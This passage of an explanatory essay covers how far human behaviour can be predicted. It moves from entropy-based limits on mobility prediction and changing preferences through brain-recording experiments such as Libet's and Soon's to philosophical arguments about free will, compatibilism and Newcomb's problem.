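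They calculated the limit without building such an algorithm, using the entropy of each person's movements, which measures in bits how uncertain the next location is. Someone equally likely to be at any of 64 towers has an entropy of six bits (log₂ 64). Knowing how often she visits each tower lowers the entropy, and knowing the order of her visits lowers it further. For example, if Nadia is at work at 4 p.m. on a weekday, she will probably still be there at 4:30 and at home by seven. With the order included, the typical entropy was 0.8 bits, about as uncertain as a choice among 1.74 equally likely places.

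To estimate this entropy, the researchers used an idea from file compression. At each hour in the record, we look for the shortest stretch of movements, starting from that hour, that has not occurred before. If Nadia repeats herself a lot, we have to go a long way to find something new. The entropy is then approximately

S = log₂ n / (average length of these stretches),

where n is the number of hours. In a complete 90-day record, log₂ n is about 11, so an entropy of 0.8 bits means that a typical stretch runs for about 14 hours before it differs from everything earlier.

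A result called Fano's inequality converts entropy into a limit on accuracy. If a person moves among N places, the highest possible accuracy Π satisfies

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right, and the last is the uncertainty about where she is if it is wrong. With N at 64 and Π at 0.93, the first two terms add up to 0.37 and the last is 0.42. Their total, 0.79, is close to the measured 0.8.

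Location was unknown for about 70 percent of a typical person's hours, so Song and colleagues extrapolated to a complete record, using a method they had tested on 100 people with hourly data. They also measured a simpler kind of regularity by guessing that a person would be at their most common location for that hour of the week. This guess was right about 70 percent of the time, rising to 90 percent at night.

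### Corrections to the 93 percent

Most of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. For example, anyone can predict where Nadia will be one second from now. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) measured this effect using GPS data from 604 people in Copenhagen, mostly students. With hourly intervals and areas about as large as those Song and colleagues used, the estimated limit of predictability was 95.5 percent, but guessing that a person would not move was right 88.3 percent of the time.

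They then removed the time spent in each place and asked only where people would go next. The estimated limit fell to 71 percent. A simple method that guessed whichever place most often followed the current one was right 40 percent of the time.

Other researchers have questioned the calculation itself:

- Song and colleagues let N be every place a person had visited, but nobody can get from one place to all the others within the hour. If only ten places are within reach, 0.8 bits of entropy imply a limit of about 90 percent instead of 93. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) cites a refined estimate of 81 to 85 percent based on this idea.
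- Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *On Predictability of Time Series*, point out that the original paper did not make clear which logarithm to use when estimating entropy. Many later researchers used natural logarithms in one formula and base-2 logarithms in the other, which makes the entropy about 31 percent too low. In records of which people met each other, correcting this lowered the average limit from 63 to 39 percent. Xu, Yin and colleagues did not recalculate the 93 percent.
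- The estimate can also be too low. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, report neural networks that predicted movements more accurately than the supposed upper limit.

The estimated limits are sometimes close to the accuracy that models achieve. Xin Lu and colleagues calculated a limit of 88 percent from another set of phone records, and simple models reached at least 87 percent. Nobody can observe the true limit directly, so *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests estimation methods by altering real records more and more and checking whether each method's estimate falls as it should.

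So 93 percent is best understood as a rough limit for one task, predicting which large area a person will be in an hour later. It doesn't conflict with an R² of 0.2 for predicting grades six years ahead. A forecaster of movement gets new information every hour, and most of its correct predictions come when nothing changes. Always guessing "no child" was 85 percent accurate for the same reason. Guessing the average earns no credit in the Fragile Families scores, so a model can score well only by predicting how each family will differ from the rest.

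### When preferences change

Over years, people's preferences can change along with their circumstances. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed to explain many apparent changes in preferences without any change in basic tastes. On their account, someone who listens to a lot of classical music becomes better at enjoying it, so an hour of music gives her more of something she always wanted. A researcher could then model her choices using only a fixed utility function and a record of what she has done.

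Other theories allow preferences to change. In Hayashi's theory, people choose their own future preferences, among other things. Franz Dietrich and Christian List instead suppose that people's preferences depend on which features of the options currently motivate them. If Nadia starts to care about animal welfare, her ranking of the canteen's dishes changes systematically, even though the dishes are the same.

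A forecaster can also treat change statistically. Let w be the weight Nadia gives to spicy food, and suppose that each year

next w = m + r·(w − m) + shock,

where m is her long-run average, r measures how much of this year's difference from that average remains next year, and the shocks are random, with a typical size of 1. If r is 1, her taste drifts. The typical error of a forecast grows with the square root of time, to 3 after nine years and 5 after twenty-five. If r is 0.8, her taste keeps returning towards m and the typical error never exceeds 1.67, however far ahead we look. Two people whose tastes change equally from one year to the next can therefore be very different to predict over decades.

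### Choosing an unknown life

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in a 2014 book that some changes leave even the person deciding on them unable to predict what they will prefer afterwards. In one of her examples, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your vampire friends say that it's wonderful, but that no human can understand what it's like. They might be right, or becoming a vampire might change people's preferences so that they like being one.

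Paul thinks that having a first child is transformative in two ways. It is epistemically transformative, meaning that you can't know what it is like until you do it, and personally transformative, because it may change what you care about most. If Nadia can't imagine what being a parent would be like for her, she can't assign it a utility, so she can't choose by comparing expected utilities in the usual way. Paul suggests that she might instead decide based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

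Richard Pettigrew replied that Nadia can treat her future utility as uncertain, like other facts she doesn't know. If evidence from parents similar to her suggests a 70 percent chance that parenthood would have a utility of 10 for her and a 30 percent chance that it would have a utility of −5, its expected utility is 5.5. She can use this estimate without knowing what parenthood feels like, just as a patient can decide whether to have a treatment without having experienced it.

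This leaves the problem that her values may change. In a later book, Pettigrew proposes that she should take a weighted average of how her present and future selves would value each life. Suppose Nadia now values life with a child at 3 and life without one at 5. If she became a parent, she would value her life at 9, and if she stayed childless, she would still value hers at 5. With equal weights, having a child scores 6 and not having one scores 5. If her present self gets three quarters of the weight, having a child scores 4.5, which is less than the 5 for not having one. So the answer depends on the weights, and on whether there is a common scale for the two selves' utilities.

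Paul objects that if Nadia relied on other parents' reports, she would be letting statistics replace her own point of view in one of the most personal decisions of her life. Pettigrew's reply seems to show that she can choose rationally, but it doesn't remove this discomfort. An outside forecaster has neither problem, because he doesn't need to imagine parenthood from her point of view. In the Dutch survey, people's stated intentions were the best single predictor of who would become a parent.

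### The end of history

People may also underestimate how much they will change. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some to predict how much their personality, values or tastes would change over the next ten years, and others to report how much these had changed over the past ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. The researchers called this the "end of history illusion".

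In one study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play now.

Comparing different people leaves room for other explanations, because the 40-year-olds may misremember their younger selves and the two groups grew up at different times. The researchers checked the personality results against a survey that had tested the same people about ten years apart, and the actual change was similar to the change their own participants had reported. This suggests that people remember their past personality fairly well, but it doesn't show that they accurately remember their old tastes in food or music.

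A more serious criticism is that even someone with no illusion could produce the same pattern. Suppose Nadia has five favourites, such as a food and a band, and knows that each has a 40 percent chance of changing within ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so if someone asks about them one at a time she predicts no changes, even though on average two will change. Numerical ratings can produce the same pattern when a person expects to change but doesn't know in which direction. To test for an illusion properly, researchers should ask people how likely they are to change, then follow them for ten years.

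This objection doesn't apply to the concert prices, since a sensible buyer would pay less for a ticket she might not want. But people may also value an old favourite less because they have already seen the band or because it is past its best.

### Predicting the change itself

If Nadia's tastes change according to a stable rule, a forecaster who knows the rule can predict her later preferences from her present ones. But the rule may change too. She might be open to new tastes at 20 and set in her ways at 50, and the forecaster would need another rule to predict that change. Like the hierarchy of preferences about preferences, this series of rules can end if the rules at some level stay fixed, but whether they do is an empirical question.

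Even a fixed, perfectly known rule for how people change can't predict someone's future without information about what will happen to them. A model might correctly predict that children's grades tend to fall after a parent dies, but to predict Bella's grades, it would also have had to predict her father's death. Nadia could use the rule to learn how people like her tend to change if they have a child or move abroad, but not whether she will do either. Such a conditional forecast may be more useful than an unconditional one to someone deciding what to do.

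Some rules also predict that change will occur but not its direction. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a finding that people who visit new places more often are harder to predict. A forecaster can learn from Nadia's record that one in ten of her trips will be to a new place, and be right for years, while having little idea where she will go. The same may be true of her values, since she will come to care about some things that nobody has yet thought of.

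## Brain recordings, prediction and free will

Neuroscientists have tried to predict choices over a much shorter range, from a fraction of a second to several seconds ahead. In their experiments, a person's brain activity gives some indication of what she will do before the moment she says she decided. The decisions are very small, such as when to flex a wrist, but some writers have concluded from the results that free will is an illusion.

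### The urge to move

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked students to flex the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. Each student watched a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and reported afterwards where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that begins before voluntary movements. The researchers lined up the recordings by the moment the muscle became active and averaged them over 40 movements at a time.

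Libet and colleagues had enough data from five students. When these students reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to act. Libet didn't reject free will, because he thought people still had time to veto the movement after they became aware of the urge.

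Later experiments have generally found the same order of events, according to the review *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023). But the reported time of the urge varies from 74 milliseconds before the movement in one study to about 355 in another, and the wording of the instructions also affects people's reports. Triggiani and colleagues conclude that the clock method isn't accurate and that nobody yet knows how to find out when an intention becomes conscious.

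Another objection is that the students had consciously agreed to move long before the readiness potential began. *The performance of mind* argues that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. The experiment also gave them only one movement to make, so it couldn't show whether brain activity predicts which of several options a person will choose.

### Left or right

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues scanned participants' brains while they watched letters that changed every half second. Participants pressed either the left or the right button whenever they felt the urge, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They pressed after 21.6 seconds on average and, according to these reports, made 89 percent of their decisions in the last second before the press.

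The researchers trained a program to recognise patterns of brain activity that preceded left and right presses. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about the choice seven seconds before the reported decision. The scanner's signal lags behind neural activity, so the activity itself may have occurred up to ten seconds before the reported decision. Errors in reading the letters could not plausibly explain a gap that long.

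However, the predictions were not very accurate. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports that they were right 55 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even at 60 percent accuracy, a prediction supplies only about 0.03 of the one bit needed to identify the button. The low accuracy could mean that the choice was already made and the scanner read it badly, or that the participant was leaning slightly towards one side and could still go either way. Medical Xpress (2008) quotes Soon's team as saying that they still had to investigate whether people can reverse a decision that these brain areas have prepared.

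The predictions may also have a more ordinary explanation. People are bad at producing random sequences, and Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska reported in 2012 that a program given only people's earlier button presses could predict the next one about as well as the brain scans did. Soon and colleagues say they made sure that no information carried over from one trial to the next. But if a person's recent presses influence her next one, the brain activity that the scanner detects may reflect that habit.

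The same laboratory repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011), Bode, He and colleagues again found predictive patterns in the frontopolar cortex, and these became more stable as the decision approached. In questionnaires, participants said they had decided spontaneously. The study had only twelve participants, chosen because they naturally pressed the two buttons about equally often and at a moderate pace.

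### Drifting noise

Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the early part of the readiness potential is not a decision at all. In their model, some quantity x in the brain drifts up and down, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. Over each short interval Δt,

change in x = (I − k·x)·Δt + noise.

I is a weak, constant input that comes from the instruction to move at some point. The term k·x is a leak that pulls x back down. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, below the threshold, and the person would never move. With noise, x fluctuates around that level until a random run of upward fluctuations carries it over the threshold.

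The average recording would then show a gradual rise before each movement, even though nothing special happened when the rise began. Similarly, if we averaged a river's level over the days before every flood, we'd find a steady climb, but only because we had left out the times when the river rose and then fell again. Libet's method has the same bias because it works backwards from movements. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) develops the model using noise in which each moment resembles the one before, as in real brains.

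Schurger's team tested the idea by sometimes interrupting people with a sound and asking them to press a button at once. If x is already near the threshold when the sound comes, they should respond quickly. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that the fastest responses followed a slow drift in voltage that had started well before the sound, although nobody could have known when the sound would come.

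If the model is right, the decision to move happens when x crosses the threshold, much later than Libet thought. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) cautions that the evidence for random fluctuations is still indirect. A model in which the signal climbs in a straight line, at a speed that varies from trial to trial, can explain many of the same results.

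### Choosing a charity

People have no reason to flex a wrist now rather than two seconds from now, so it would make sense for noise to determine the timing. Choices that people care about may work differently. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, participants chose which charity should get $1,000, while in others both charities got $500 regardless of the participant's choice.

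Maoz and colleagues detected a readiness potential before the arbitrary presses but not before the consequential ones. In single trials, the voltage fell significantly in the last second before an arbitrary press for 14 of the 18 people, and before a consequential press for only 5. Consequential choices took more than twice as long, but this didn't seem to explain the difference. The pattern was similar when the researchers compared the half of participants who were faster at consequential choices with the half who were slower at arbitrary ones.

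Schurger's model predicts this finding if the values of the options, rather than noise, drive consequential choices. The finding makes it hard to apply Libet's results to choices for which we hold people responsible, but it doesn't show that conscious thought drives those choices, since some other unconscious process could come first.

The participants had also rated the charities beforehand. Those ratings agreed with 91 percent of their consequential choices, and with 99 percent when they had rated the two charities very differently. The ratings agreed with only 52 percent of arbitrary presses. Asking people what they cared about therefore predicted their consequential choices far better than the brain scans had predicted arbitrary ones.

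### Tones and implants

A newer way to time intentions is to interrupt people and ask whether they were already preparing to move. Some studies using this method found a readiness potential only when people said yes, which suggested that the signal reflects a conscious intention. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, suspected that these studies had included trials in which people were too close to moving to stop. They told 24 students to cancel any movement when they heard a tone, and separated the trials in which the students failed to stop. In the other trials, the signal before the tone was unrelated to whether students said they had been preparing. The apparent link returned when the researchers included the failed trials.

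Electrodes inside the brain give much clearer signals. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* describes recordings from single neurons in patients' medial frontal cortex, a region involved in preparing movements. The neurons' activity began to rise several hundred milliseconds before the reported urge to move, and rose more on the side of the brain that controls the hand the patient chose. Itzhak Fried and colleagues, who made the recordings, reported in 2011 that they could detect a coming decision from 256 such neurons with more than 80 percent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the reported urge. This is better evidence of prediction than Libet's averages because the method works on single movements.

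The neurons that send the final command seem to become active later. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a paralysed man with 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. A computer detected when he intended to close his hand and stimulated his muscles to do it. In some trials the researchers switched off the stimulation, so his hand didn't move. In those trials, the neurons began responding an average of 14 milliseconds after he said he had formed the intention. The estimate is uncertain by about 120 milliseconds either way, and it comes from one man with unusual experience of controlling a machine. But it suggests that the reported intention comes at about the same time as activity in the last cortical area before movement, while activity in frontal areas starts earlier.

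### From prediction to unfreedom

None of these experiments measures freedom, so it takes further argument to get from them to the claim that nobody chooses freely. One version, applied to Nadia's lunch, goes like this:

1. Someone with the right equipment could reliably predict her choice before she makes it.
2. If so, something had already settled the choice.
3. If something had already settled it, she could not have chosen otherwise.
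4. If she could not have chosen otherwise, she did not choose freely.

The brain recordings give limited support to step 1, since the accurate predictions are made less than a second ahead and the earlier ones are barely better than guessing. But the argument doesn't depend on brain recordings. Nadia's coffee order is predictable on 99 mornings out of 100, and a friend who knows her well could probably predict many of her important choices too.

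Step 2 is doubtful because a forecast can be reliable whether or not the world is deterministic, as in the coffee example. Perfect prediction over a long period would be better evidence that earlier events determine Nadia's choices, but nobody has achieved it.

Who settled the choice also depends on what counts as the person. Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008) points out that "we" might mean our conscious selves, the whole mind, or the whole system of body, brain and mind. If Nadia is only her conscious self, unconscious activity that leads her to choose curry looks like an outside influence, but if she is the whole person, that activity is part of how she makes up her mind.

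Whether step 3 is true depends on what "could" means. Nadia could have had the soup in the sense that it was on the counter, she knew how to order it, and she would have got it if she had wanted it. All of this can be true even if her love of curry made her choice certain. But if "could" means that she might have chosen soup with her tastes, her brain and everything else exactly the same, step 3 is true and the dispute is about step 4.

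Harry Frankfurt attacked step 4 in 1969 with an example that involves a predictor. Suppose a surgeon wants Nadia to choose curry and has secretly put a device in her brain. If he sees a sign that she is about to choose soup, he will make her choose curry instead. She chooses curry for her own reasons, and he does nothing. She could not have ended up choosing soup, but she seems to have acted freely, because the surgeon played no part in what she did.

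The usual objection is that if the sign guarantees what she will choose, the example assumes that earlier events settle her choice, and people who think such a choice can't be free have no reason to call this one free. If the sign is only reliable, she could still have chosen soup at the last moment. The example can probably persuade undecided readers, but it won't persuade committed opponents.

### Acting on one's own preferences

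Compatibilists believe that people can have free will even if determinism is true. On a simple version of their view, Nadia acts freely when she does what she wants and nobody forces or prevents her. A friend who predicts her choice from her tastes can therefore be predicting a free choice. It would be more worrying if her choices were unpredictable because they had nothing to do with her preferences, since she would then have lost control of what she did.

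The simple version has trouble with addiction, because an addict who takes a drug is also doing what he wants. Frankfurt deals with this in his theory of higher-order desires, where a person acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. An unwilling addict, who wants not to be moved by his craving, fails this test. A willing addict passes it, though the timing of every dose may be equally predictable for both. If Frankfurt is right, predictability can't be what makes the unwilling addict unfree. His theory also faces a regress problem, because it has to explain what gives the higher-order desire its authority without appealing to a still higher one.

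Incompatibilists reply that Frankfurt should also consider what caused Nadia's preferences. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known version of this argument. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world before Nadia was born together imply everything she does. She has no control over those laws or that past state, so, van Inwagen argued, she has no control over what they imply, including her choice of lunch and her desires at any level.

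Derk Pereboom illustrates this with examples of manipulation. Suppose neuroscientists secretly gave Nadia her love of curry and a sincere wish to be someone who acts on it. She would pass Frankfurt's test, but most people would hesitate to say that she chooses freely. If determinism is true, everyone had just as little control over how genes and upbringing gave them their preferences.

A compatibilist can say that the neuroscientists matter because they had a plan for Nadia and bypassed her ability to judge reasons, while an ordinary upbringing helps to form that ability. This difference is real, but it may not fully explain why the neuroscientists matter, since a bad upbringing can leave someone just as unable to question what she wants. Others reply that the incompatibilist asks for too much. List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, calls control over the entire history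 of one's preferences "ultimate freedom" and considers the demand for it unrealistic. It would require Nadia to have chosen her first preferences before she had any preferences to base the choice on.

The incompatibilist's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict Nadia's choices. If determinism is false, chance events in her brain wouldn't obviously make her free, since she has no more control over them than she had over her childhood.

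### Does decision theory assume free will?

Christian List, by contrast, argues that the success of theories of choice is evidence for free will. His definition of free will is more demanding than that of many compatibilists. It requires that a person act on goals, have more than one option that is really possible, and cause her actions through her own mental states.

His argument has three main steps:

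1. Decision theory explains a choice by listing a person's options and showing why she prefers one. If only one option had ever been possible, there would have been no choice to explain.
2. We can't explain human behaviour well without theories of this kind.
3. When our best explanations require something, scientists usually conclude that it is real, as they do with gravity and the Higgs boson.

To support the first step, List considers a theory of choice without alternative possibilities. If someone is offered an apple, a banana and a coconut and takes the apple, then under this theory she must have falsely believed that she could take any of the three, when she could take only the apple. Her menu would depend on her beliefs rather than on the fruit on the table. Economists could then no longer record choices without knowing what people think, which would undermine the idea of revealed preference.

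He sees no conflict with prediction. He doesn't drink alcohol, and anyone who knows this can predict that he will order something else in a bar, but he could still order a beer. Astronomers predict an eclipse by working out what must happen under the laws of nature, whereas someone who predicts a choice from a person's preferences works out only what it would make sense for her to do, which leaves her other options possible.

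The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa disagrees. He knows that he won't jump out of the window, just as he knows other ordinary facts about the world. To deliberate rationally, he has to treat jumping as possible, but his knowledge of himself rules it out. He concludes that free will is an illusion, but one that people need in order to make rational decisions. List replies that jumping is possible but would be irrational.

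A more serious objection is that decision theory may need only a weaker kind of possibility. A chess program compares dozens of moves and picks the one with the highest score. Its code and the position on the board determine which move it picks, but its list of legal moves is still accurate, because the list records what would happen if the program picked each one. We can likewise read Nadia's menu as a list of what she would get if she chose each dish. This reading keeps the menu observable and is compatible with determinism.

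The second step is also open to question when it comes to prediction. Zhu and colleagues' neural network predicted choices in games very well without any built-in theory of choice. A defender of List could say that the network predicts choices without explaining them, and that its inputs still describe a set of options. That seems fair, but then his case depends more on explanation than on predictive success.

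### Taking or leaving a prediction

Rummens and Cuypers look for freedom in how people respond when they learn of a prediction about their own behaviour. They suggest that a person has "take-it-or-leave-it control", meaning that she can let a forecast stand or act against it, depending on what else she finds out. For example, Nadia may hear that she will buy a certain blender and be happy to buy it. But she may refuse if she also learns that the forecaster made the prediction in order to manipulate her, or that a biological mechanism she dislikes is behind her urge to buy.

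This ability is compatible with determinism, because the mechanism that responds to the new information can follow strict laws. It also fits the idea that freedom involves responding to reasons, since the person doesn't automatically defy every prediction.

One objection is that someone outside the situation could still foresee whether she will accept or reject the prediction. If earlier events settle her response, an incompatibilist will say that her control over it makes her no freer. Rummens and Cuypers only conjecture that this control is an essential part of free agency.

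The control is also limited in practice. They accept that it is an empirical question whether a person's response to a prediction can override the urge behind the predicted action. An unwilling addict may hear that he will take the drug tonight, badly want to prove the prediction wrong, and take it anyway. Nadia also can't accept or reject a prediction she never hears about, and she never hears about almost all of those that shops and websites make about her.

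### Details that cannot be copied

In a 2013 essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a kind of freedom that a physical system has only if no outside observer could predict its behaviour, or even give accurate probabilities for it. A radioactive atom lacks this freedom because physicists know the exact odds that it will decay in the next hour.

Aaronson's proposal relies on the no-cloning theorem in quantum mechanics, according to which no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. One measurement gives only part of the information about the state and generally disturbs the rest. Suppose some of Nadia's choices depend on tiny quantum details in her brain, which chaotic processes amplify. A forecaster could not copy those details without disturbing them. If those details also trace back to the beginning of the universe and no one has measured them along the way, he might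 not even have a basis for assigning them probabilities.

Aaronson takes no view on whether people have this freedom. He says his hypothesis would be false if outside observers could predict human brains as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator. This makes it more testable than most theories about freedom, though nobody can carry out the test yet. Much of what Nadia does is already predictable from information that is easy to copy, such as her habits, so any freedom of this kind could only apply to the rest of her behaviour.

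The main objection is that unpredictability is the wrong test for free will. List points out that the weather is hard to predict but has no free will, and that his own refusal of alcohol is predictable but free. If a detail that can't be copied tipped Nadia towards curry, it's hard to see why that would make the choice more hers. Aaronson's defenders can reply that his proposal treats unpredictability as necessary for freedom but not sufficient, so the weather isn't a counterexample. They would still have to explain why a perfectly predictable refusal of a drink isn't free.

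### Newcomb's problem

A reliable predictor also creates a problem for theories of rational choice. The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nadia sees two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday, a predictor that has been right 99 percent of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that one, and left it empty otherwise.

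| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Nadia takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the action that would be the best news about what she will get. If she takes only the opaque box, there is a 99 percent chance that the million is there, so she can expect $990,000. If she takes both, she can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so by this theory she should take only the opaque box.

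Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what her action can cause. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing she does now can change that. In either case, taking both boxes gives her $1,000 more, so she should take both. People who take both usually end up poorer than people who take one, but causal decision theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31 percent taking one.

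The predictor need not be anywhere near perfect. If its accuracy is a for either choice, the evidential theory recommends one box whenever

a × 1,000,000 > (1 − a) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which is true when a is above 50.05 percent. So the 60 percent accuracy of the brain scans would be enough, if it applied to choices of this kind. One box would then have an expected value of $600,000, and both boxes $401,000.

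The two theories disagree about whether Nadia should treat her own choice as evidence about what is in the box, but not about whether she is free. Both treat taking one box and taking both as options open to her. The predictor may have used a complete scan of her brain or an old essay in which she argued for taking one box. A compatibilist can call her choice free in either case, but an incompatibilist would want to know whether earlier events made it inevitable. Neither the accuracy of the prediction nor the better argument about which boxes to take answers that question.

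### What people think

In 2005, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues tested whether people think perfect prediction rules out free will. Participants read a story about a supercomputer that knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, and correctly predicts that a man called Jeremy will rob a bank. In the survey, 76 percent said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. If most people believed that perfect prediction ruled out free will, compatibilists might seem to be using the term in a different sense from most people.

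Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter published a version about brain scanning in 2014. In their story, a woman called Jill wears a brain-scanning cap for a month, and neuroscientists use it to predict everything she thinks and decides, even when she tries to trick them. Nahmias later reported in *Scientific American* that more than 80 percent of participants thought such technology was possible, and 87 percent said Jill still had free will. About three quarters disagreed that the technology would show that people lack free will. Participants worried more about control than about prediction, and most thought people would remain free as long as nobody could use the technology to manipulate their brains.

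But participants may not have fully accepted the story. In 2017, David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Shaun Nichols reported, based on six experiments, that people bring their own belief in undetermined choice into stories about perfect prediction from the brain. A participant who reads that the scanner is always right may still assume that Jill could have made a choice it didn't predict. If so, the participant's answer doesn't show that they think free will is compatible with determinism.

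People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In a 2007 study, Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens. When they asked in general terms whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86 percent of participants said no. When they described a man in that universe who murders his wife and children, 72 percent said he was fully responsible. Anger at the murder may distort people's judgement, or a concrete case may help them see what they really think about responsibility. Professional philosophers also disagree. In the 2020 survey, 59 percent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 percent towards a free will that requires determinism to be false, and 11 percent towards the view that there is no free will.
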